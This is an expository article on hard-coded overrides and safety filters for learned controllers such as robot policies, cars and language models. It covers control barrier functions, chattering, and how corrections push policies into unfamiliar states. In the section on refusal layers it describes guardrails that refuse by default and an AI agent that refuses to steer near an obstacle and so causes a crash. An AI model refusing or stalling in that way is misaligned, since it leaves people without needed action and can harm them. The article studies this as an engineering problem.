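# Hazards of hard-coded overrides on learned controllers

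## How an override takes control from a learned controller

A learned controller, or policy, is a program that has learned from data or reward how to choose its next action based on what it observes. Policies control robots and automated cars. A language model is also a policy, since it maps the text so far to the next piece of text. Nobody can predict what a large neural network will do in every situation by examining its internals, so engineers often place an override between the policy and the world. An override is a fixed rule that can block an action, replace it, or stop the machine.

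Overrides are older than neural networks, and some have saved lives. In May 2016, a student F-16 pilot passed out over Arizona in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Then an automatic system rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021). The same arrangement works when the controller is a neural network instead of a human pilot. Hobbs and colleagues point out that checking the override gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and engineers don't have to repeat the check when the controller changes.

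The hazards begin because engineers usually design the policy and the override separately, but the machine has to run on both.

### What a policy learns, and where

Engineers train policies in two main ways. In imitation learning they record a competent demonstrator, for instance the camera images and steering angles from many hours of human driving, and adjust the network until its output matches the recorded action. In reinforcement learning the policy tries actions, usually in a simulator, and receives a number, the reward, after each one. The training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, write the objective in its standard form: find the policy that maximises

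E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + … ]

Here s is the state of the machine and its surroundings, a is the action, and R is the reward. The factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the runs that the policy produces.

States that never come up in the training runs don't count toward the average reward, so training does nothing to make the policy good at them. Imitation has the same gap, because a driver who never leaves the lane leaves no record of how to get back into it. In a state that the training data cover poorly (an out-of-distribution state), the network still outputs an action, but training has not shaped that action to be sensible. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) lists this among the reasons why even a correctly written reward does not guarantee a safe policy. An override can catch a bad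 action in an unfamiliar state, but it can also bring the machine into such a state, since its corrections lead to places where the policy alone would not have gone.

### The loop and its parts

Without an override, the policy's output goes straight to the motors or the screen. With one, there are two actions to keep apart, the proposed action and the executed action:

executed action = S(state, proposed action)

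Hobbs and colleagues give the override, S, two aims. The first is to keep the system within its safety constraints, and the second is to stay as close as possible to the proposed action. A safety filter is an override that checks every proposed action in this way and changes it only when a safety condition would otherwise fail.

S needs the state as well as the action because full throttle is harmless on an empty road and fatal in front of a wall. It also needs to look ahead. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which has broken no constraint because it hasn't hit anything, but can't brake in time. A car with maximum braking a, at distance d from the wall, can stop in time only if its speed v satisfies v² ≤ 2ad. With braking of 8 metres per second squared and 20 metres of road, the limit is just under 18 metres per second, or about 64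 kilometres per hour. An override that waits for a violation therefore acts too late, so it has to act while the car can still stop.

A component called the monitor makes this judgement. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023), whose review *The Safety Filter* brings many designs under one scheme, distinguish monitors that evaluate a function prepared in advance from monitors that simulate the future. The second kind simulates the machine carrying out the proposed action once and then handing over to a simple, trusted backup controller. If the backup still reaches a safe condition in the simulation, the monitor allows the action.

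Either way, the monitor produces a number, the safety margin, and the override compares it with a trigger threshold. In the notation of Cao and colleagues, the proposed action goes through if Δ(s, a) > Δ_min, and otherwise the override acts. Raising Δ_min makes the override intervene earlier but causes more false triggers, where it acts when there is no danger. Lowering Δ_min risks missed triggers, where there is danger and the override doesn't act. The filters that Krasowski and colleagues survey may reject a safe action but never approve an unsafe one, provided that the mathematical model behind the check covers everything the real system can do, which is a demanding condition.

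In the handback, control returns to the policy, which resumes from whatever state the override left the machine in. Hobbs and colleagues call an override latched if the backup keeps control until a set release condition holds, and unlatched if the policy resumes as soon as the system is back in a safe state. In the traditional Simplex architecture, which pairs a high-performance controller with a simple safe one, the safe controller kept control permanently after a switch, as Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) note in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. Later versions switch back. For spacecraft docking, Dunlap, Hibbard and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Run Time Assurance Approaches for Safe Spacecraft Docking*, use an unlatched filter for ordinary corrections and a latched backup for faults or for a human operator who wants to pause and investigate.

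### Four ways to intervene

The simplest override stops the machine. An escalator's emergency button, for example, cuts the motion without substituting another action. Stopping is appropriate only where standing still is safe. A car can often come to rest, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep flying, and Hobbs and colleagues give circling in a safe loop as the equivalent.

An override can instead switch to a backup controller. A robot vacuum cleaner does this when its battery runs low and it leaves its cleaning route to drive to its dock. The backup has its own modest goal and does not use the main controller's proposed action. In practice, switching differs little from stopping, because the safe controller in a Simplex design "typically performs simple halt procedures", according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

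An override can make the smallest safe correction by choosing the safe action closest to the one the controller proposed. For example, if the driver of a delivery van presses for 120 kilometres per hour, a speed limiter can hold the van at 100 and leave the steering to the driver. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) demonstrated this approach on adaptive cruise control and lane keeping.

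An override can remove unsafe options before the controller chooses. An automatic gearbox that locks out reverse at motorway speed works this way, so the driver's choice doesn't need correcting afterwards. For a policy that assigns probabilities to its actions, the override sets the unsafe ones to zero and scales up the rest. Suppose a policy gives 60% to turning left, 30% to going straight and 10% to turning right, and left is unsafe. Straight then gets 75% and right 25%. The drawback is that the override must work out the safe options at every step, before there is a proposed action to check. Krasowski and colleagues add that a policy cannot learn properly if the method can verify only one or a few actions.

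### The barrier condition

The smallest safe correction needs a precise account of "safe", and the most common one is the control barrier function, or CBF. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) set out the theory in *Control Barrier Functions*. Take a function h of the state x that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. It is a CBF if in every state at least one available action u satisfies

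ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes, and α is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words, the margin may shrink, but the less of it remains, the more slowly it may shrink, and at the boundary it may not shrink at all. Some earlier versions required ḣ ≥ 0, which forbids any approach to the boundary even from far away. Ames and colleagues call this stronger than necessary.

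The filter then solves a small optimisation problem at every step. For a system whose motion follows ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, it picks the u that minimises

½‖u − u_proposed‖² subject to ∇h(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) ≥ −α(h(x))

The first part is the squared distance from the proposed action. The second is the barrier condition, where ∇h is the gradient of h. Minimizing a squared distance under linear constraints is a quadratic program, and computers can solve small ones fast enough to do so continuously.

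For example, suppose a cart rolls towards a wall and must stay at least half a metre from it. The policy sets the cart's speed u directly and proposes 1 metre per second throughout. If d is the distance to the wall, then h = d − 0.5 and ḣ = −u. With α(h) = h, where the coefficient is 1 per second, the condition reduces to u ≤ h, so the executed speed is the smaller of the proposed speed and h.

| Distance to wall (m) | Margin h (m) | Highest permitted speed (m/s) | Executed speed (m/s) |
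|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The filter changes nothing when the cart is far from the wall. *Inverse Optimal Safety Filters* (2021) sets the same requirement for a good filter in a similar one-dimensional case. The cart starts to slow at 1.5 metres from the wall, and the margin decays exponentially without ever reaching zero, with 37 centimetres left after one second and 5 after three. α determines how late the filter acts. With α(h) = 2h, the cart keeps its full speed until it is 1 metre from the wall, then slows twice as sharply.

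The cart's h is simple because the cart can change speed instantly. A car takes time to slow down, so its h has to include the stopping distance, as in 2ad − v². Hsu and colleagues warn that finding a valid h is often the hard part for complicated machines. The guarantee also holds only for the model of the machine, so it no longer applies if the real machine behaves differently enough.

Within those limits, the approach has worked on a fighter jet. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports fourteen test scenarios over five flights of a modified F-16. In every scenario, the override kept the aircraft within its limits on g-force, altitude and position, even when the pilot deliberately tried to break them. Instead of solving a quadratic program, this override blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, whose share rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as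 the aircraft approaches a limit. The results are strong evidence that the mathematics works on a real aircraft. But the override was supervising a trained pilot who knew what an override is, so the flights don't show how a neural network behaves after a correction.

### Refusal layers

A refusal layer is a classifier, rule or router around a language model that blocks, cuts off or redirects its output. It largely fits the same scheme. The state is the conversation so far, and the proposed action is the model's generated reply. A classifier serves as the monitor, a cut-off score is the trigger threshold, and the handback usually comes with the user's next message. A refusal is a stop, routing a risky question to a more cautious model is a switch to a backup controller, and taking the payment tool away from a shopping assistant removes an option. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) formulate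 language-model guardrails as safety filters in *From Refusal to Recovery*. They observe that existing guardrails typically supply only the monitor and don't specify what to do once it fires. When no other response is specified, the system refuses by default.

The smallest safe correction is harder to carry over to text. It needs a distance between actions, and Krasowski and colleagues note that there may be no such distance when actions are separate items instead of points on a scale. Adding the word "not" to a sentence reverses its meaning, so the number of changed words is a poor guide to how much two replies differ in danger.

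Text also has no momentum, so a reply cut off halfway just stays on the screen. This makes stopping a natural default for chatbots, but the default transfers badly to models that act, because a moving car keeps moving when its commands stop. Pandya and colleagues describe an AI agent that refuses to steer a car as it nears an obstacle at high speed, and so causes the accident through inaction.

It is harder to decide what h should measure for text than for a car. People can agree on whether a car has touched a wall, but there is no agreed boundary around toxic speech, let alone an agreed distance from it. *Enforcing a Strict Safety Margin in LLM Text Generation* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) applies barrier mathematics to text, with simulations on a small transformer. It treats the generation of a sentence as a path through the model's internal states and keeps that path a set distance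 inside a toxicity threshold. The proof is about the classifier's score, so if the classifier misjudges a harmful sentence, the text can do harm even though the margin looks ample.

Pandya and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring outcomes instead of words. For their simulated shopping agent, the margin is the budget minus the cart total, in dollars. This works wherever the harm can be measured on a scale. It also works where the text becomes a command to a machine, because a filter can then check the command with ordinary physics, as *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026) describes. Nobody has a comparable measure of how cruel or misleading an answer is.

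### Harm prevented, task failed, new harm caused

Suppose the cart's job was to pick up a box 30 centimetres from the wall. The filter would keep the cart from ever reaching the box, leaving it safe by the filter's standard but useless. Computer scientists have long distinguished safety, meaning that bad things do not happen, from liveness, meaning that good things eventually do. Ames and colleagues trace the notion of safety to Leslie Lamport's work in 1977. A filter of the kind described here enforces only safety. *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026) shows formally that a controller that always reaches its target on its own may no longer do so behind a filter. Hsu and colleagues recall early automated cars that failed to merge onto a moderately busy highway and took the off-ramp instead.

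A failed task wastes time or money, or tries people's patience. New harm is injury or damage that would not have happened without the override, as when a car brakes hard for a shadow and the driver behind runs into it. Comparing the same situation with and without the override shows which kind of outcome occurred. If harm occurs only without the override, the override prevented it. If nobody is harmed either way but the job gets done only without the override, the result is a failed task. The categories can overlap because some tasks, such as steering around an obstacle, are themselves protective.

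Crash counts alone do not show these problems. In simulated driving, Pandya and colleagues compared their own filter, which steers to safety, with a monitor that could only stop. The stopping monitor had the lowest failure rate, but this was an artefact because the simulation ended at the moment of the stop, when a real car would still have been moving. The monitor also completed no more journeys than the unprotected models.

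In another of their tests, the filter interrupted a simulated driver, played by a language model, with written advice. Failures fell from 54.7% of runs to 25.4%, and successes rose from 44.9% to 64.2%. Runs that neither failed nor reached the goal rose from 0.4% to 10.4%, so part of the drop in failures was offset by more unfinished journeys. With a driver that followed only urgent advice, the share of unfinished runs fell from 5.8% to 1.3%. These totals don't show whether the filter caused new harm. Some of the crashes in the 25.4% may be ones that the driver alone would have avoided, and any estimate of net risk, the total expected harm with the override compared with the total without it, has to count them.

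## How corrections push a policy into unfamiliar states

When a filter lifts a robot's hand ten centimetres to clear a milk carton, it prevents a collision, but it may also move the hand to a position where no demonstrator ever put it. The policy then has to choose its next action from there.

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, saw this happen with a CBF filter they built for vision-language-action models. These policies take camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on top of the cabinet", and output a robot arm's movements. Sometimes the arm avoided the obstacle but never finished the task. The filter had pushed it into states that were rare in the training data, such as unusual heights above the table, where the policy could behave erratically and fail to get back to its goal. Hu and colleagues call this safety-induced distribution shift.

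### From one correction to a failed task

A policy's actions affect what it sees next, whereas an image classifier's mistakes don't change the next image it gets. A driver who steers too far left, for example, sees a different view of the road. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains how this can multiply the mistakes of a policy that learns by imitation. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε at each step in the states that the demonstrator visited, and a run lasts T steps. If it recovered immediately from every mistake, it would make about Tε mistakes per run. But a mistake can take it into states that the demonstrator never showed it, where it may get every remaining step wrong. The first mistake can come at any of the T steps and can spoil up to T steps, so the expected number of mistakes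 can reach T²ε. With an error rate of one in a thousand and a run of 100 steps, the policy could average up to 10 mistakes per run instead of 0.1.

Statisticians call a change in a model's inputs covariate shift. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) describes the loop that drives it, in which a small error leads to unfamiliar states, where further errors are more likely.

A safety filter can also push the machine out of familiar states. If it does so with probability p at each step, the same counting gives a worst case of T²(ε + p). Better training on the same demonstrations lowers ε but may not lower p, which depends on where the obstacles are. Corrections can be frequent. The filter tested in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) changed about a quarter of all control steps, although many corrections are too small to move an arm into an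 unfamiliar state.

This counting suits problems where an action is either right or wrong, like a move in chess. Robot arms take continuous commands, and an imitator's commands are nearly always slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that the error can grow exponentially with the length of the run. This can happen even if the machine is stable, meaning the effect of any single push dies away. An error that grew by 10% per step would be almost 14,000 times as large after 100 steps. The theorem describes the worst cases for simple policies that react smoothly to the current state, so real robots often do better. Simchowitz and colleagues also proved that ordinary imitation avoids the problem if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the expert's usual path.

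*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer et al., 2025) proves that two common practices in robotics prevent the exponential growth of errors under certain conditions. One is to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions during recording, so that the data include examples of getting back on course. The other is action chunking, in which the policy plans a short sequence of actions and carries it out before planning again.

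Neither the noise nor the chunking was designed for use with a filter. The noise is random and usually small, whereas a filter's push can be large and always points away from the obstacle. Chunking can make recovery harder because the policy can't respond to a correction until the next chunk. In Agarwal's simulations, a chunk held ten commands, or half a second of motion, and each command specified a small displacement from the hand's current position. If the filter changes the third command, the hand still carries out the remaining seven as planned for the old route, but from a different starting point.

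### Measuring the shift

Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention-Robust VLA*, give the shift a mathematical definition. Let p_demo(s) be the distribution of states in the demonstrations, and let p_filter(s) be the distribution of states that the policy visits when it runs behind the filter. Training makes the policy good on average over p_demo, but in use it needs to be good over p_filter. The distance between two distributions q and r is their total variation:

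TV(q, r) = ∫ |q(s) − r(s)| ds

This is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have no states in common. (Many textbooks divide it by two.)

Huang and colleagues' remedy, which they call InteR-VLA, is to record demonstrations that complete the task in more varied ways. Let p_varied be the distribution of states in these extra demonstrations, and β their share of the whole data set. The whole data set then has the distribution

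p_mix = (1 − β) p_demo + β p_varied

If the varied demonstrations are closer to the filtered states than the ordinary ones are, adding any number of them provably brings the data set closer too. In symbols, if TV(p_varied, p_filter) < TV(p_demo, p_filter) and β > 0, then TV(p_mix, p_filter) < TV(p_demo, p_filter).

For the proof, subtract p_filter from both sides of the formula for p_mix:

p_mix − p_filter = (1 − β)(p_demo − p_filter) + β(p_varied − p_filter)

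By the triangle inequality, the absolute value of a sum is at most the sum of the absolute values. Taking absolute values and integrating therefore gives

TV(p_mix, p_filter) ≤ (1 − β) TV(p_demo, p_filter) + β TV(p_varied, p_filter)

By assumption, the last term is less than β TV(p_demo, p_filter). The right-hand side is therefore less than TV(p_demo, p_filter), which completes the proof.

Suppose an arm can be in only two regions, its usual path and the space above it. The ordinary demonstrations spend 95% of their time on the path and 5% above it. With the filter on, the arm spends 60% of its time on the path and 40% above it, so the distance is 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.7. Varied demonstrations that spend half their time in each region are 0.2 away from the filtered states. If three quarters of the data are varied demonstrations, as in Huang and colleagues' main experiments, and the rest are ordinary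 ones, the mixture spends about 61% of its time on the path and 39% above it, and the distance falls to 0.025.

The theorem is modest because much of its result follows directly from its assumption. Nobody knows p_filter when recording the demonstrations, so the demonstrators have to guess which variations will bring the demonstrations closer to it. Total variation also ignores the distance between states, so demonstrations that pass one centimetre from the filtered states count as no closer than demonstrations across the room. Finally, the proof treats p_filter as fixed, but a policy trained on new data proposes different actions, receives different corrections and visits different states.

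### Braking along the planned path

A filter can also prevent the shift by changing the robot's speed but not its path. *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (Römer, Balletshofer et al., 2025) presents such a path-consistent filter for diffusion policies, which produce a chunk of actions by repeatedly refining random noise.

The system turns the chunk into a smooth path, timed to stay within the robot's speed and acceleration limits. Then, up to a thousand times per second, the filter takes the next short stretch of the path and adds a stopping motion that also stays on the path. It computes everywhere the robot and the person could be during that time, allowing for sensor errors and the person's top speed. If they can't collide, the robot continues. Otherwise, it carries out the last stopping motion that passed the check. The robot therefore always has a safe stop available, as long as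 the person moves no faster than the filter assumes.

Stopping can itself be unfamiliar, however. Demonstrators rarely stop halfway to a block, so a policy that takes the arm's speed as an input may have no training data for an arm at zero speed in mid-reach. Römer and colleagues therefore designed the policy to receive camera images and joint angles but no velocity. A stopped arm then looks much like an arm passing through the same point, and the policy can propose the same next movement. In the simulated tests, the policy did receive positions from the last two time steps, so it could have inferred the speed, but braking still did almost no harm to its performance. Leaving out velocity would suit throwing or catching less well, because the right action depends on the arm's speed.

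Römer and colleagues compared the filters on three simulated tasks, Lift, Can and Square, and added a moving ball as a hazard. The policy for each task had learned from 200 human demonstrations. The table gives the percentage of 100 runs that completed the task. One version of the braking filter required the robot to be stationary before any possible contact, and the other allowed it to touch the hazard gently.

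| Set-up | Lift | Can | Square | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different low-level controller, no filter | 100 | 99 | 74 | 91 |
| Joint-space control, filter off | 92 | 83 | 34 | 70 |
| Joint-space control, CBF filter | 11 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Joint-space control, braking, no moving contact | 97 | 80 | 30 | 69 |
| Joint-space control, braking, gentle contact allowed | 93 | 85 | 38 | 72 |

The fair baseline for judging the filters is 70% average success, not the 91% in the first row. The first-row controller moved the hand directly in space, while all the other set-ups converted the policy's commands into joint movements. That conversion alone lowered average success to 70%, most likely because it introduced small inaccuracies that mattered on Square. Compared with that baseline, the CBF filter lowered success by 66 percentage points, and braking caused no measurable drop. Planning the path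 from the whole chunk was also important. Filters that braked in the same way but handled each action separately averaged only 41% and 44%.

The gap was smaller on a real arm. Römer and colleagues had the robot put red blocks in a box while a person took green ones from the same table, and ran each test 30 times. The robot succeeded in 43% of runs with the CBF filter, 80% with braking, and 77% with no filter. Without a filter, though, it broke the safety rule in every run, and for about two thirds of the time. Across all the real tasks, which included taking blocks from a person's hand and feeding a printed face with a fork, success averaged 80% with braking and 79% with no filter.

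Plots of randomly chosen sorting runs show the CBF filter pushing the hand outside the region the demonstrations covered. When the policy recovered, it usually took a few seconds. The plots are consistent with unfamiliar states causing failures, but they don't prove it, since a detour can spoil a task in other ways, such as by using up the time.

In *PC-Diffuser*, Ku and Lyu (2026) found a similar advantage in simulated driving. They selected 68 scenarios in which a learned planner crashed every time. The collision rate fell to 10.3% with corrections that could change only the car's speed, but only to 79.3% with a filter that could also steer. In one example, that filter sent the car into the oncoming lane. The comparison does not isolate the effect of keeping to the path, because their system also fed each correction back to the planner while it was still refining its route. When they corrected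 only the final plan, the rate was 16.9%, still far below 79.3%. Because the planner alone crashed in every scenario, the test couldn't detect crashes that a filter causes where the planner would have driven safely.

### Varying the demonstrations

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a fixed obstacle blocked the shortest route in every run, so the robot couldn't just wait for its path to clear. Two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, controlled a real arm that had to put a sponge in a basket or close a drawer. The filter followed Hu and colleagues' design.

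Each policy learned from 200 demonstrations per task, 50 of which took the direct route in every condition. The other 150 also took the direct route in the ordinary data. In the varied data they curved or shifted to one side, although nothing blocked the way, and in the avoidance data they went over or around an obstacle. The table gives the percentage of 20 runs that completed the task, including runs that hit the obstacle.

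| Model and task | Ordinary data, no filter | Ordinary data, filter | Varied data, filter | Avoidance data, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5, sponge | 30 | 5 | 65 | 75 |
| π0.5, drawer | 45 | 5 | 75 | 90 |
| GR00T, sponge | 35 | 40 | 75 | 75 |
| GR00T, drawer | 70 | 40 | 70 | 90 |

With ordinary data and no filter, the arm hit something in every run. The filter prevented every collision, but π0.5's success rate fell to one run in 20 on each task. The policy often failed early, and its average progress, scored from 0 to 1 with credit for approaching, grasping, carrying and placing the sponge, fell from 0.38 to 0.13.

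GR00T did worse with the filter on the drawer but not on the sponge, where the five-point difference is one run. The same filter can therefore disrupt one policy much more than another. If only runs that finished without a collision count as successes, the filter improved the results in all four rows, because the policies had no such runs without it.

With the filter still on, the two more diverse kinds of data raised the success rate to between 65% and 90%. The number of demonstrations was the same, so the improvement came from their content. In the sponge task, success also rose as demonstrators showed more ways around the obstacle. The diverse data also helped with obstacles of unfamiliar size, type or position, where ordinary data did at least 20 points worse in every setting.

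The filter was still necessary after training on the new data. Without it, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs when trained on the varied data and in 65% when trained on the avoidance data. With unfamiliar obstacles, these rates fell to 50% and 35%.

Judging by these numbers, the new policies headed for the obstacle less often than π0.5 trained on ordinary data, which never avoided it without the filter, so the filter had less to correct. Part of the improvement may come from fewer corrections rather than better recovery after them. Counting the corrections per run would help separate these effects. The theorem can't separate them, because it assumes that the filtered states stay the same after retraining.

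### Filters that raise task success

Other experiments with the same kind of filter found the opposite effect on average. Hu and colleagues tested theirs with π0.5 in 1,600 simulated runs with obstacles. The filter raised task success from 57.8% to 67.5% when the arm could both move and rotate its hand freely, and from 50.9% to 68.1% when the filter and policy controlled only the hand's position. Without the filter, the arm often knocked over objects, which then hid the target or got in the way. A filter can therefore improve task success by preventing such accidents, though it can also reduce it by forcing detours that the policy can't handle.

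On the longest tasks, success with full movement fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. This is consistent with compounding errors, since mistakes have more time to build up in a longer run. But with position-only control, success on the same tasks rose from 35.8% to 43.8%, so length does not fully explain the results. The location of the obstacles probably matters too. They blocked the arm's path in only half of Hu and colleagues' scenes and stood near the target in the others, but they blocked the path in all of Huang and colleagues' scenes.

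Agarwal's results on the same benchmark show why total task success is a poor guide to what a filter does. His filter guarded the arm's wrist and forearm as well as its hand, and total success barely changed, at 61.6% with the filter and 60.0% without it. The published rates imply the following breakdown, in percent of runs:

| Outcome | No filter | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Finished without a collision | 15.1 | 52.9 |
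| Finished after a collision | 44.9 | 8.7 |
| Failed without a collision | 1.5 | 21.9 |
| Failed after a collision | 38.5 | 16.4 |

Runs that were safe but unsuccessful rose from 1.5% to 21.9%, but failures after a collision fell by about as much, so the rise isn't strong evidence that corrections make a policy fail. Many of the safe failures may be runs that would have failed anyway and now fail without a collision. Only a run-by-run comparison from the same starting positions could show how many runs failed because of the filter.

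Park, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Route-Guided CBF-QP Repair for Safe Vision-Language-Action Models*, suspected that the policy fails because the filter gives it no way back to its path. A CBF filter corrects one action at a time and doesn't plan a route around the obstacle. It can keep an arm safe at the obstacle's edge but not get it past, and in some systems this causes chattering, a rapid alternation between the policy's action and the correction. Park and colleagues had the filter plan a short detour with a point where the arm should rejoin its path. With ten runs per task, the share of runs that finished without a collision rose only from 47.2% to 49.7%, and it fell on one of the four groups of tasks. A gain that small could be due to chance. Giving the arm a way back is apparently not enough if the policy still acts badly along the detour.

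None of these robot experiments measured injuries. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the filter prevented every collision but led to sponges left out of the basket and drawers left open. These failed tasks are not evidence that corrections hurt people. A correction could conceivably lead to injury if the policy behaves erratically in an unfamiliar state and moves a part of the machine that the filter doesn't monitor. Hu and colleagues' filter protected only the hand, and they warn that the rest of the arm can still collide. In Agarwal's comparison, also guarding the wrist and forearm lowered the collision rate from 31.3% to 25.2%. But no collision in either experiment was traced to a correction.

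### Choosing between the remedies

Braking along the path works when the hazard will move away. If a person reaches for a block, the robot slows or stops until the hand withdraws, then continues from a familiar state. But if a box is on the path, the robot waits indefinitely. Römer and colleagues designed their method for moving obstacles and leave fixed ones to future work. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, a robot that could only brake would presumably have stood still until time ran out. Ku and Lyu also warn that emergency braking can be hazardous in dense traffic.

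Varied demonstrations let the robot leave its path, but someone has to record them by guiding the arm through the task. The effort may be moderate. With 50 extra demonstrations instead of 150, π0.5 completed 50% and 60% of its sponge runs when trained on the two kinds of diverse data, compared with 5% when trained on ordinary data. Some of the benefit carried over between tasks. When Huang and colleagues combined 100 avoidance demonstrations of the sponge task with 100 ordinary demonstrations of the drawer task, success on the drawer task was 65%, again compared with 5%. Both tasks took place on a table with a few obstacles, though. A robot that works in a whole house can be pushed off course in many more ways, so demonstrators would have to cover far more situations.

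The two remedies solve different problems, and these experiments never compare them on the same task. They could be combined in a robot that brakes first, leaves its path only if the obstacle stays, and has been trained on data that cover the detour.

*TAIL-Safe* (2026) offers a third approach, a recovery filter that guides the policy back to regions where it is likely to succeed. The filter finds those regions with a learned score for each combination of state and action. But the score also depends on training data, so it may be least reliable in the states most unlike that data.

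Ross and colleagues dealt with unfamiliar states more directly in their original paper. They let the policy act, asked the expert what the policy should have done in each state it reached, and retrained it on the answers. If engineers kept the filter on during those runs, the new data would come from the states the policy reaches under the filter. But the expert would have to be available for every round, and training with the filter on can also change what the policy learns.

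## Oscillation, deadlock and the return of control

A policy will usually propose the same action when it gets the same observation. If an override blocks that action and the machine soon returns to where it was, the policy proposes the action again and the override blocks it again. Depending on the override's rule, the machine then shakes, swings back and forth or stands still.

### How chattering starts

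Suppose a cart moves along a track in steps of 5 centimetres, one every 0.1 seconds, and must not pass the 1.00 metre mark. Its target lies beyond this limit, so the policy always proposes a step forward. Whenever that step would take the cart past the limit, the override moves the cart back one step instead.

| Time (s) | Position (m) | Proposed next position (m) | Override acts? | Actual next position (m) |
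|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 0.90 | 0.95 | no | 0.95 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.00 | no | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.00 | 1.05 | yes | 0.95 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 1.00 | no | 1.00 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 1.05 | yes | 0.95 |

From then on the cart moves back and forth between 1.00 and 0.95 metres, reversing ten times a second. It never passes the limit, so a count of violations would not reveal the oscillation.

This is called chattering. *Scalable Safety-Preserving Robust Control Synthesis for Continuous-Time Linear Systems* (Kaynama, Mitchell and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes it from Zeno behaviour, in which an idealised model that can switch at any instant switches infinitely often in a finite time. A digital controller can switch at most once per time step, but switching that often can still strain motors.

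One remedy is to keep the override on for longer. If it holds until the cart is below 0.80 metres, it drives the cart back five steps to 0.75, and the policy takes five steps to bring it back. This cuts the reversals to two a second but widens the swing from 5 to 25 centimetres. Under both rules the override is in control half the time, and the cart travels half a metre every second with no net progress. A filter that makes the smallest safe correction ends the oscillation but leaves the cart stuck at 1.00 metre, where the closest safe action to a step forward is no step.

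Real machines have momentum and delays, so even a filter that makes the smallest possible correction can cause them to oscillate. *Filter-Aware Fine-Tuning for Safe Humanoid Whole-Body Tracking* (Mohnot, Helten and colleagues, 2026) describes this in a humanoid robot whose learned policy copies a reference motion. In one test, the reference reached into a space occupied by a ball. The CBF filter held the robot's hand back to keep it off the ball, and the policy responded to the resulting gap between hand and reference by reaching forward again. The robot oscillated violently and knocked the ball away.

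### Looking more than one step ahead

Engineers long described chattering only in words. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, proposed ways to measure it and a filter designed to reduce it. One of their measures is the largest single correction. Another adds up how fast the executed action u changes over a run with time steps of length δt:

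√( Σ ‖(uₖ − uₖ₋₁)/δt‖² )

Their filter is a predictive one. At every step it plans a short sequence of actions that keeps the machine within its limits and ends somewhere a trusted controller can keep it safe. It carries out the first action and then plans again. The standard version chooses the plan whose first action u₀ is closest to what the policy π proposes in the current state x₀:

minimise ‖π(x₀) − u₀‖²

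This one-step objective puts no cost on later corrections. The filter therefore lets the machine run almost up to the limit, where only a large correction will do, and after the correction the approach begins again. The multi-step objective also counts the corrections that the filter expects to make over the next M steps:

minimise w₀‖π(x₀) − u₀‖² + w₁‖π(x₁) − u₁‖² + … + w_{M−1}‖π(x_{M−1}) − u_{M−1}‖²

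In the experiments each weight was 0.85 times the one before, so with M = 10 the last correction counted just under a quarter as much as the first. A small correction now can avoid a large one later, so the filter starts to slow the machine earlier. The filter predicts what the policy will propose by running it on a model of the machine. That works for a neural network but not for a human pilot, because the filter can't query a pilot about future states.

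Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues tested the filters on a Crazyflie, a very small drone. The controller tried to fly it 1.5 metres to either side of a starting point, while the filter had to keep it within 0.75 metres of that point and below half a metre per second. Near the limits, the drone's average swing fell from 16.3 centimetres with the one-step filter to 3.6 centimetres with the ten-step filter. The table gives averages over five flights of 497 time steps each, with corrections in metres because the commands were target positions.

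| Measure | No filter | One-step | One-step with penalty on fast changes | Ten-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate of change of commands (m/s) | 2.59 | 30.26 | 15.86 | 6.18 |
| Largest correction (m) | – | 0.46 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Time steps corrected | – | 76 | 299 | 194 |

The ten-step filter shook the drone much less but intervened two and a half times as often, so counting interventions would have made the better filter look worse. Penalizing fast changes is simpler, but the penalty applies everywhere, and in a simulation it altered a quick movement that was already safe.

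The drone's controller was a classical formula, not a learned policy, but the simulated tests, on a cart balancing a pole, included two policies trained by reinforcement learning. In those tests, the rate of change fell by up to 73%, and planning ten steps ahead took about 60% more computing time. The one-step filter chattered even though its model of the cart was very accurate, so a better model alone would not have stopped the chattering.

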